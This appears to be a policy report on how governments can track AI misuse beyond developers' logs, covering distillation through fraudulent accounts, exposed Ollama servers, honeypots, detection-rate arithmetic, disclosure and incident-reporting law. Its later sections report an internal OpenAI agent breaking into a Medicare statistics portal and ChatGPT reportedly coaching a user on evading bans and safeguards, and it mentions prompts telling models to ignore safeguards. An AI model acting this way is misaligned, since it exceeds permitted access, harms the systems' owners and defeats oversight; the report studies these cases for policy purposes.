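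Investigators of the hypothetical fraud would have to start from its effects. Victims could hand over the messages they received, and banks could trace payments. Police who found the gang's computer might recover every prompt, including those a developer would have deleted after 30 days. But they would first have to identify the suspects, whereas a developer can use its logs to find previously unknown suspects.

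Evidence of this kind can add up to knowledge of how models are used when the output itself is illegal and someone collects it. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation among others, note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material, a finding that did not require users' logs. It is harder to learn about model use from fraudulent emails, because they look much the same whether a person, a closed model or an open-weight model wrote them.

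Technical methods may eventually recover a little more. Model provenance means working out which original model a copy, variant or output came from, and Casper and colleagues describe three approaches:

- **Watermarking** gives a model some identifiable property. Some watermarks are added while the model generates text, and users can switch these off. Others are built into the weights and are harder to remove.
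- **Heritage inference** compares the weights of different models to work out which descends from which. Researchers have used it to reconstruct family trees of published models.
- **Proof of training** aims to verify that a model went through a particular training process.

An investigator could use these methods to identify a seized model as a modified version of a well-known one, but not to learn what its owner had used it for. Comparing weights also requires access to them, and a gang has no reason to publish its model's weights. Internet scans can find some self-hosted models left exposed online, but not the many that run behind a firewall or on a laptop.

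### Resold and pooled accounts

When access is resold, the developer still receives the requests, and can often store them, but doesn't know who sent them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a professional trade in anonymous access to premium models, which relies partly on creating large numbers of accounts automatically and abusing free trials.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network in which one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests from different customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it. The reseller spread the accounts across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds, so some of the traffic may have passed through systems where Anthropic had no stored requests to examine.

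The reseller knows who its customers are, or at least how they pay. A developer can sometimes identify them without the reseller's help, from what users type or from request metadata, such as the time and network address of a request. This works best for a large organisation with regular habits. A lone fraudster who sends a few dozen requests a day through a shared account would be much harder to identify.

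Pooling also distorts usage statistics. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so anyone there who uses a reseller may appear in its records as a customer somewhere else. A government that used those records to judge who was adopting a model, or where its misuse came from, could be badly misled even if the developer had kept every request. People who want to avoid attention can also split their activity between companies so that none sees enough to recognise it.

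### Copying a model through its answers

Anthropic found the large reseller while investigating distillation campaigns like the one OpenAI uncovered. It reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000.

The collecting left plenty of evidence. Anthropic noticed accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and says it traced some of them to individual DeepSeek researchers. It caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's launch. Outsiders can't check most of this, though Anthropic says other companies had seen some of the same activity.

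The original developer cannot see what people do with the new model. The copier has usage records if it hosts the model itself, but nobody has central records if it publishes the weights. Banning all 24,000 accounts would not show Anthropic how people use the abilities that had already been copied. Anthropic also expects copied models to lack its safeguards, which seems likely because training on a model's answers doesn't reproduce the filters and account checks around it.

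Anthropic also argues that officials who don't know about distillation may take fast progress at Chinese companies as proof that restrictions on selling advanced chips to China have failed. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it supports those restrictions and competes with the companies it accuses. It's also hard to tell how much of any model's ability came from copied answers. But a government that sees only the finished model can still misjudge how its developer made it, and therefore what would slow development of the next one.

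### An exploit judged from its text

When an attack is discovered, investigators may not know which of these routes the attacker took. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who were planning to break into many organisations at once using a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. The flaw was in a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering computer systems. It let anyone with a valid username and password get past two-factor authentication, the second check at login. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

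Google Threat Intelligence Group did not believe that the criminals had used Gemini, Google's own model. It had high confidence that they had used some AI model, because the exploit script had a combination of features that its analysts associated with machine-written code. The script contained many explanatory notes like those in teaching material, a made-up severity score for the flaw, detailed help menus and unusually neat, textbook-style code. The group believed this was the first zero-day exploit developed with AI that it had found in the possession of criminals.

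Google concluded that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into a working attack. The evidence is much stronger for the second claim. The script's odd notes and invented score are good reasons to think that a model wrote it, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script. To support the claim that AI helped find the flaw, Google pointed to the type of flaw. The software's developer had written an exception that contradicted the login rules, and language models are better than traditional scanning tools at noticing such contradictions. It is therefore plausible that AI helped find the flaw, though skilled people find such flaws too.

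The difference matters to a government. If AI found the flaw, criminals have a new source of unknown vulnerabilities, and software makers may need to prepare for many more. If it only wrote the script, criminals can do something they could already do, but faster. The prompts would probably show which happened. They would also show how many attempts it took, whether the model ever refused, and whether the same people were looking for flaws in other products. Google's conclusion doesn't establish that the model had open weights. It could have been another company's closed model, and that company might have had the whole conversation in its logs.

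The same publication describes cases in which people did use Gemini. Google could quote a prompt in which one hacking group told the model to act as a network security expert and examine a router's software. It saw a North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. It could also disable accounts. But Google again had to work from the code when it examined malware that Russia-linked hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. One program checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places, only to look harmless. Google could infer that a model had probably written this filler, but it could not tell from the code who had asked for it or what else they had asked for.

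### Whether openness adds more knowledge than it removes

Supporters of open-weight models object that this account of losses leaves out what people gain. Anyone can examine published weights, test them without permission and publish the results, whereas the developer of a closed model decides what outsiders may study and which cases of misuse they hear about. Casper and colleagues, who are mostly concerned with managing the risks, agree that open weights allow more research and testing. They cite DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the strongest then available. AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work requires access to weights.

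Selective disclosure also warrants suspicion. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a public fight over open models with large commercial interests on both sides. Anthropic had recently published a report arguing that GLM-5.3, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to produce more open models. Anthropic has an incentive to publicise the dangers of open-weight models because it competes with them, while Nvidia has an incentive to play those dangers down because it sells chips to the people who run them.

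This objection is right about one kind of knowledge, namely what a model can do. AISI could test GLM-5.2's hacking abilities without relying on Z.ai's account of them, and anyone with the hardware and expertise could repeat much of that work. Nobody could do the same with a closed model whose developer refused access. Independent testing helps governments judge what an attacker could achieve.

Studying a model doesn't tell a government what people are doing with it. AISI's tests show that GLM-5.2 can carry out part of a simulated attack on a company's network, but not how many people are using it for real attacks or which targets they choose. Researchers can't learn this from the weights either, because running a model doesn't change them.

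Outsiders who have a model's weights don't automatically know even what the model can do. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models left out tests of what the model could do after someone had tampered with it. The only exception they knew of among the leading models was OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers also often fail to say how much harmful material they removed from the training data, which makes it difficult to compare models' safeguards. Outsiders can run some of the missing tests, but there are too many modified versions for anyone to test them all. Casper and colleagues therefore call for openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

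The complaint about selective disclosure weakens the case for closed models in one respect, because usage records help a government only if the developer looks at them and passes on what it finds. If it does neither, officials know no more about misuse of that model than about misuse of one running on a private laptop. But they can press the company to search its records or require it to share them, whereas they would first have to find the laptop's owner.

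## What can still be measured when no one hosts the model centrally

Only the owner of a self-hosted model has a full record of its use, but outsiders can still look for machines running models that answer requests from the internet, count downloads of the weights, and add up traffic to open-weight models at commercial hosts. These methods mostly measure general use. To learn about misuse, researchers depend on decoys, evidence that attackers leave behind, and reported harm.

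### Scanning for exposed machines

Many people who run open-weight models on their own hardware use Ollama, a free program that loads a model and passes requests to it. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An owner who changes one setting, perhaps to reach the model from another device, can open it to the whole internet, and Ollama doesn't require a password. Researchers can then find the machine by sending a short query to a huge number of addresses and noting which replies come from Ollama. The replies also list the installed models and what they support.

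SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports on 293 days of such scans, which the security researchers ran with Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet. The scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 machines in 130 countries. An observation means that a scan reached a machine. SentinelLABS sometimes calls this "activity", but it doesn't show that anyone was using the model at the time.

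Most of the machines appeared only intermittently. About 36% were observed only once, while the 13% observed more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. This persistent group of about 23,000 machines is probably a better guide to how many are exposed at any moment than the total of 175,108. Home internet addresses also change from time to time, so scans may count one computer more than once.

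More than 48% of the machines advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. SentinelLABS rates exposed machines with this ability as the most serious risk it found, because a stranger could use the model to reach whatever its owner had connected to it. But the figure covers only what the machines advertised they could support, so it doesn't show how many owners had connected anything important.

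At least 201 machines, about 0.1% of the total, ran standard prompts instructing the model to ignore its safeguards. This percentage is not the share of models without safeguards, because the researchers could see a prompt only if the machine included it in its replies, and someone who has removed the safeguards by altering the weights doesn't need such a prompt.

SentinelLABS also tried to classify each machine by type of network. Depending on the method, 16% to 19% could not be classified, and SentinelLABS concludes that nearly a fifth of this infrastructure is anonymous. If anything, this understates the problem, because a machine can be classified without its owner being known. One method placed 56% of the machines on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband, and an investigator would still have to ask the internet provider whose they were.

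The study covers only machines exposed to the internet, and skilled criminals are unlikely to leave theirs exposed. It also does not show what people used the machines for.

Other counts of exposed Ollama machines vary widely. An earlier study, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found 10,600. More than a quarter of them were not on the program's usual port (the numbered channel on which it listens), so a simple scan would miss them. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by an independent researcher who writes as insecurestack, counted about 25,000 in April 2026 using the search engine Shodan. A month later, ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* relayed a figure twelve times as high. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that the security company Rapid7 found only 7,675 on 10 November.

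The counts differ partly because SentinelLABS added up every machine it saw over almost ten months, while Rapid7 looked on one day. The rest of the gap probably comes from which ports the researchers tried and what they accepted as a genuine Ollama reply. The two studies also rank countries differently. China had a little over 30% of the machines in the SentinelLABS study, according to The Hacker News, whereas Germany came first in Rapid7's scan with 17%.

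A government could follow a trend by repeating one method, but not by combining these figures. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys compared its own results over time and found that AI-related infrastructure exposed online grew by 63% in nine months. That category covers more than Ollama, and the growth could mean that more people are hosting models themselves or only that more owners are careless about security.

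### Counting downloads

Hugging Face records how often people download each open-weight model on its platform. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading language models and puts their total downloads at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion, American models for 723 million and European models for 163 million. The report also gives a total of "over 3 billion" for the models it tracks, without explaining the difference, but the lower figure matches its regional totals.

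These figures count any request for a model's files as a download. A software company's automated tests might fetch the same small model every night without anyone reading its answers, while a cloud company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. People can also get weights from other platforms, such as ModelScope in China, or copy them from someone who already has them.

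Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal records to remove some of this noise. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds between June 2020 and August 2025. Models from before 2023 still had implausibly high download counts because outdated software kept loading them automatically. For many comparisons, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. This is a sensible way to measure which models are popular, but it would exclude a fraud gang's downloads of an older model.

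Longpre and colleagues also found that many people download models from intermediaries, who compress or adapt them to run on ordinary computers, rather than from the original developer. One intermediary, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. A developer that checked only its own download page could badly underestimate how far its model had spread.

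About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Many of these models run on a personal computer, which makes them the hardest to observe, but they are much less capable than the largest open-weight models. The figure of two billion downloads therefore doesn't measure how many people could do serious harm with the models.

### Traffic through routing services

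Routing services let developers send requests to many models at many hosts through a single account. The best-known, OpenRouter, publishes usage volumes in tokens, the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes.

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that open-weight models handled about a third of it by late 2025. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows their share rising from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Total weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion over the same period, so open-weight traffic rose from about 1.7 trillion to 195 trillion. Closed models' traffic also grew, roughly fifteenfold, although their share fell.

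Tokens are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Automated agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but made only 21% of the requests, because an agent rereads its earlier work at each step. A few agents can therefore use more tokens than thousands of people typing questions. Spending gives a different result, since closed models still account for nearly three quarters of it.

Open-weight models also gained share at Vercel, another routing service, rising from about 11% of tokens in April 2026 to 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). OpenRouter's figures are therefore less likely to be peculiar to its own customers, although both services mostly attract developers who like to switch between models.

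OpenRouter's figures leave out most other ways of reaching a model. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) lists developers' own programming interfaces, cloud platforms, companies' internal systems and consumer apps among the omissions. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but judged downloads more reliable, partly because the service attracts extra traffic for models that have no programming interface elsewhere. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that small models, which seemed to be losing popularity on OpenRouter, may have grown in total use because they are the ones people most often host themselves.

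Lambert and Brand argue that the available usage data all show much the same trends as downloads, which is true of the broad move from American to Chinese models but not of which models people use most. Llama came first in the SentinelLABS scans, Qwen in downloads, and DeepSeek in the OpenRouter data that Lambert and Brand examined. The data come from different dates, which may explain some of the difference. But each method also favours the models that suit the kind of use it can count. Qwen's small models are easy to run at home or in automatic tests, while DeepSeek's best-known models are so large that most users have to rent access.

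Routing services also learn a little about what people use models for. With customers' consent, OpenRouter used an automatic classifier to sort about 0.25% of requests and answers by topic, though Aubakirova and colleagues could not see the requests or answers themselves. Roleplay made up about half of open-weight traffic, and programming another 15% to 20%. The study had no category for misuse, so a request for malware would presumably have counted as programming. A customer who planned to make such a request could also decline to take part.

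### Asking people

Surveys can reach some users that routing services miss. The US Census Bureau already asks businesses whether they use AI, and a similar survey could ask whether they run a model on their own machines. This would work reasonably well for a hospital that self-hosts to protect patients' records, less well for employees who don't know which model is behind a product they use, and hardly at all for criminals.

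Governments can also measure fraud by surveying a sample of the public. The Crime Survey for England and Wales includes fraud that victims never reported to the police, and its estimates don't depend on any AI company's records. Victims usually can't tell whether a model wrote the messages they received, though, so such a survey can show that fraud is rising but not how much AI contributed to it.

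### Decoys and evidence that attackers leave behind

Cornelißen reports that Rapid7 found signs of uninvited access on 4,209 (54.8%) of the 7,675 exposed Ollama machines it examined. Outsiders had added models or left labels in the machines' lists of models, and some labels included the machine's own address. These lists can show that someone gained access, but they don't record what that person asked the models to do.

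Researchers can see the requests themselves by setting up decoys that look like badly configured machines and record everything that arrives. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests were only for inventory information, such as which models were installed. Only about 6% of the addresses, or fewer than 700, ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. Counting every request as an attempt at misuse would therefore have greatly overstated the number of attempts.

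Some of the visitors were more worrying. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who used its decoys between March and May 2026 to power offensive tools. Two of the tools were for automated penetration testing, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Security professionals also do this work, but they don't normally use a stranger's computer for it.

Decoys attract people who want free computing power, so they are unlikely to catch a gang that has bought its own hardware. They also can't show how many people are using the real exposed machines. Some of those people pay a middleman for access. The Hacker News describes a criminal service that scanned for exposed models, tested the quality of their answers and resold access at a discount. Sysdig, a security company that studied a similar intrusion, calls self-hosted capacity "unmetered and unattributed". The owner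 of an exposed machine may notice only a higher electricity bill.

Attackers sometimes expose records of their own AI use by mistake. The security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to people who carried out attacks for two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. According to Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, the servers held those messages as well as stolen credentials and 46 versions of the groups' file-encrypting software. Messages like these can give investigators nearly as much detail as a developer's logs. But they come only from criminals who made a mistake, and more careful ones may use AI quite differently.

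When investigators don't have the messages exchanged with a model, they can study what the model helped to make. Malware that calls a model while it runs is the easiest case, because its code has to contain instructions for the model and some way of reaching it. Analysts can read those instructions, and if the malware calls a commercial host, they can ask the host about the account used.

More often, the model wrote the malware beforehand and plays no further part. Analysts then have only the code to examine, as Google's did with the zero-day exploit. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that it is hard to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model. Attackers can also delete comments that suggest a model wrote the code. As attackers learn which features reveal AI use, analysts could recognise fewer cases even if AI use does not fall.

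Researchers can estimate how much of a large collection of text came from models by counting words that models overuse. This might show that a growing share of scam emails is machine-written, but it wouldn't show which models the scammers had used.

### Public incident databases

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm involving AI, largely from news coverage and public submissions. They include cases regardless of how the model was accessed, and anyone can check the reports behind an entry. But an incident is recorded only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public. A fake video of a politician will probably be recorded within days, but a ransomware attack on a small company by someone using a self-hosted model probably won't be, because the company can't see that the attacker used a model.

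The number of entries also depends on how interested journalists are in AI and how many people are available to process submissions. The count is therefore a poor guide to whether misuse is rising, though individual cases can still help readers learn what forms it takes.

These databases are also less independent of AI companies than they seem. News about AI-assisted hacking and propaganda often begins with a threat report from a company like Anthropic or OpenAI. If misuse moves to models that those companies can't observe, the companies will have fewer cases to publish and journalists will have fewer to cover. A government that compared the databases with the companies' reports might then mistake them for two independent sources showing a decline in misuse.

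### How recorded misuse can fall while actual misuse rises

Every count of misuse mixes two things: how much misuse there was, and how likely someone was to detect it. For several forms of access, the relationship is:

recorded misuse = the sum, over forms of access, of (actual misuse × chance of detection)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators detect 40% of misuse when a developer hosts a closed model, 10% when a commercial host runs an open-weight model, and 2% when users host a model themselves. These detection rates stay the same for two years, but some users move to open-weight models.

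| Form of access | Chance of detection | Actual cases, year 1 | Recorded, year 1 | Actual cases, year 2 | Recorded, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, hosted by its developer | 40% | 800 | 320 | 500 | 200 |
| Open-weight model at a commercial host | 10% | 150 | 15 | 400 | 40 |
| Self-hosted model | 2% | 50 | 1 | 600 | 12 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 336 | 1,500 | 252 |

Recorded misuse falls by 25% even though actual misuse rises by 50%. The overall detection rate halves, from 33.6% to 16.8%, only because a larger share of misuse happens where detection is difficult.

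A government may know from an earlier study that about a third of cases come to light. If it assumes that this is still true in year 2, it will divide the 252 recorded cases by 0.336 and conclude that there were 750 cases, half the real number. There would also have been 252 recorded cases if actual misuse had fallen to 750 and nobody had changed models. The government can't tell from the records alone which of these happened, although the first calls for more preparation and the second suggests that existing safeguards are working.

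Traffic data can at least show the government that its assumption is doubtful. If open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rises from 31% to 78% in a year, it would be rash to assume that misuse hasn't shifted toward them too. But most of the traffic is legitimate, and criminals may switch faster or slower than other users, so the government shouldn't use 78% in the formula as open-weight models' share of misuse. Detection rates are even harder to estimate, because a company can't count the misuse it missed. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, for example, covers only misuse that the company caught.

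A second, independent source would help a great deal. Suppose police and banks, starting from victims, uncover 10% of cases whichever kind of model the criminals used. They find 100 cases in year 1 and 150 in year 2, a 50% rise that matches the rise in actual misuse. Because the company records fell over the same period, the discrepancy would strongly suggest that detection had changed.

The overlap between the two sources shows that the companies' detection rate halved, a drop that was not visible in their own figures. In year 1, about 34 of the 100 cases that police and banks found would also appear in the companies' records. In year 2, only about 25 of 150 would, so the share fell from 34% to 17%. Dividing the number of cases in the companies' records by this share gives an estimate of all cases: 336 divided by 0.336 is 1,000 for year 1, and 252 divided by 0.168 is 1,500 for year 2. Ecologists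 estimate fish populations in much the same way, by tagging some fish, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have tags.

If the police also seized the criminals' computers, they could see which form of access each case involved. About 60 of their 150 cases in year 2 would involve self-hosted models, and the companies would have recorded only one or two of those. Comparing the police and company records would show where detection was failing and by how much.

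Real investigators would struggle to get such clean results. They would need to establish that a case involved AI and then match it to a company's records, but a banned account may have no obvious connection to a victim's complaint. Some criminals are also good at avoiding both companies and the police, so they would be missing from both sources and the estimate would be too low.

The method also fails if one source supplies cases to the other. Suppose half of the 150 police cases in year 2 had started with tips from AI companies. Those 75 would all be in the companies' records, along with about 13 of the other 75, so the companies would seem to have caught 88 of 150, or nearly 59%. The same calculation would then give about 430 cases of misuse, less than a third of the true number.

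## What reaches governments, and what does not

A government may not know how people are using AI models because nobody recorded it, or because a company recorded it and didn't pass it on. A law that makes companies report what they know can't help if nobody recorded anything.

Governments learn about AI incidents from companies' public reports, private tips, referrals to the police, legally required incident reports, and tests that government institutes run themselves. Sometimes a company has stored evidence of an incident but hasn't looked at it yet, so nobody knows about the incident. Officials can't easily tell this situation from others in which they receive no information.

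### What companies publish

Any government, even one with no contact with AI companies, can read the misuse reports that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish. But each company decides which cases to include and when to publish them. Companies also decide which cases of their own AI agents misbehaving to disclose, and when. OpenAI had published 19 such cases by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

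The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities produce, measures how much AI companies make public. For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators and let the companies contest the results. The average score was about 41. Companies did worse than that on usage and impact:

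| Company | Usage data | Impact | Post-deployment monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| Alibaba | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 25% | 29% | 43% |

The usage indicators cover how much people use a company's main model, what they use it for, and in which countries. The impact indicators cover which products and customers depend on that model. The monitoring indicators include whether the company discloses misuse incidents and how it works with governments after the model's release. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model.

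Even a company with a high score may not have disclosed usage data, because the Index generally gives a company the point if it says that it lacks a piece of information and names who has it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, both said that they lack information about how their customers use the models. It is still useful for a government to learn what a company doesn't know.

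A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a developer may lack the data or may have it and not publish it. DeepSeek can't know what people do with copies of its models on their own machines, but it also runs its own app and programming interface and could publish figures for those. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than developers of closed ones, but the most influential open-weight developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were all in the bottom half.

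The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 in 2024, but this doesn't show how much less companies disclosed, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year, which is a clearer warning sign. The Index also can't measure what companies tell governments in private. Wan and colleagues note that Chinese companies may have their own ways of coordinating with the Chinese government.

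A more recent review by the non-profit Partnership on AI found that companies disclose more about ordinary use than about harm. Its researchers examined more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 companies (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). They concluded that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but does not know how common harms or serious incidents are. Partnership on AI rated the leading companies' progress as significant on sharing usage information and moderate on reporting incidents, and the other companies' progress as limited on both. Companies probably disclose less about incidents partly because the information can be used to sue them, while usage figures can help them sell their products.

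### Private tips and referrals to the police

A company can privately give the authorities names and account details that it wouldn't publish. Unless a law requires a report, the company decides whether to make one, and outsiders can't check how often it does or which governments it tells.

In the most serious known case of a company deciding against a referral, the user later carried out a mass shooting. The attacker killed eight people in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school. The Wall Street Journal reported afterwards that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems flagged conversations about violence. Staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral, an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm.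 It contacted the police only after the shooting.

OpenAI's monitoring worked, in that its systems found the conversations, people reviewed them and the company closed the account. The Canadian police did not get the information because OpenAI chose not to send it. No one can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, and a tip might have made them take those concerns more seriously.

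The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT either, as OpenAI later found a second account. ChatGPT had reportedly given the attacker tips on avoiding another ban (MobileSyrup, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026).

Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its rules. It would now consider referring users to the police even if they had not described the target, means and timing of an attack, and it would set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. It said that under the new rules it would have referred the account it banned in 2025. OpenAI sets these rules itself and can change them again.

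A lower threshold also has drawbacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for talk of violence, and that ten of those users would go on to attack someone. If the company referred every account, the police would receive 999 reports about people who would never attack anyone for each one about a future attacker. They would have to investigate many people, including novelists and people in distress, over private conversations. If the company waited for a named target and date, it would send far fewer reports but miss attackers who kept their plans vague. A government can't judge whether the company has set the right threshold if it never sees the cases the company decided not to refer.

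Months later, Canadian authorities were still trying to find out what had happened. In September, a reporter for the American magazine Mother Jones published some of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation. In October, OpenAI asked a court to review that order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

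Lawsuits could reveal more information, since courts can order companies to disclose records. OpenAI already faces several over the shooting, and British Columbia was considering its own in July, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. may 'use the courts' to sue OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). This is a slow way for a government to learn about a risk, and it is possible only because the government knows which company to sue. If the attacker had used a self-hosted model, investigators would have had only whatever records were left on the attacker's devices.

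### The Medicare breach

In the Medicare case, OpenAI was investigating its own agent and did not have to weigh any user's privacy. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent did not have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

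Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The delay had three parts:

| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody, though OpenAI had the records |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI, but no one in the Australian government |
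| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, but not the prime minister's office or the national cyber security bodies |

OpenAI documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It may have noticed it somewhat earlier, which would shorten the first period and lengthen the second. OpenAI took weeks to find a break-in at a government website, even though it was the agent's developer, host and user and so had better access to the evidence than any company has when a customer misuses a model.

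OpenAI then emailed a Services Australia address for security tips from the public. It explained that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records. The email arrived at 2.42am, and nobody at the agency noticed it until a daily check of the inbox the following afternoon. Staff did not confirm the weakness until 15 September.

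Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public while in New York for the United Nations. He said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reported his anger at the delay. Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). While OpenAI was deciding what to send, the Australian government could not check those systems for the same weakness or warn the people who ran them.

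The government caused part of the delay. Services Australia treated the message as an ordinary tip about a software flaw, and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after Services Australia received it. The government has since set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Reporting laws in December 2026

The EU and California already require some AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York will soon do so:

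| Law | Status | Who must report | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that follow the code of practice |
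| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No practical effect before December 2027 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants | The same | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
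| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | Broadly the same as in California | 72 hours |

Most of these duties cover only what a company already knows, but Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. This could produce information that nobody would otherwise have gathered.

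But Articles 72 and 73 have little to apply to yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules on high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), most will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. In its reasons for the change, the EU doesn't list Articles 72 and 73 among the postponed rules. However, the delay covers the section that defines which systems count as high-risk, and without that definition nobody seems to have a duty to monitor or report. The EU has also dropped its plan for a binding template for monitoring plans, and the European Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

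The duties for general-purpose models, including those in Article 55, began on 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, and penalties became possible a year later. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets more precise deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

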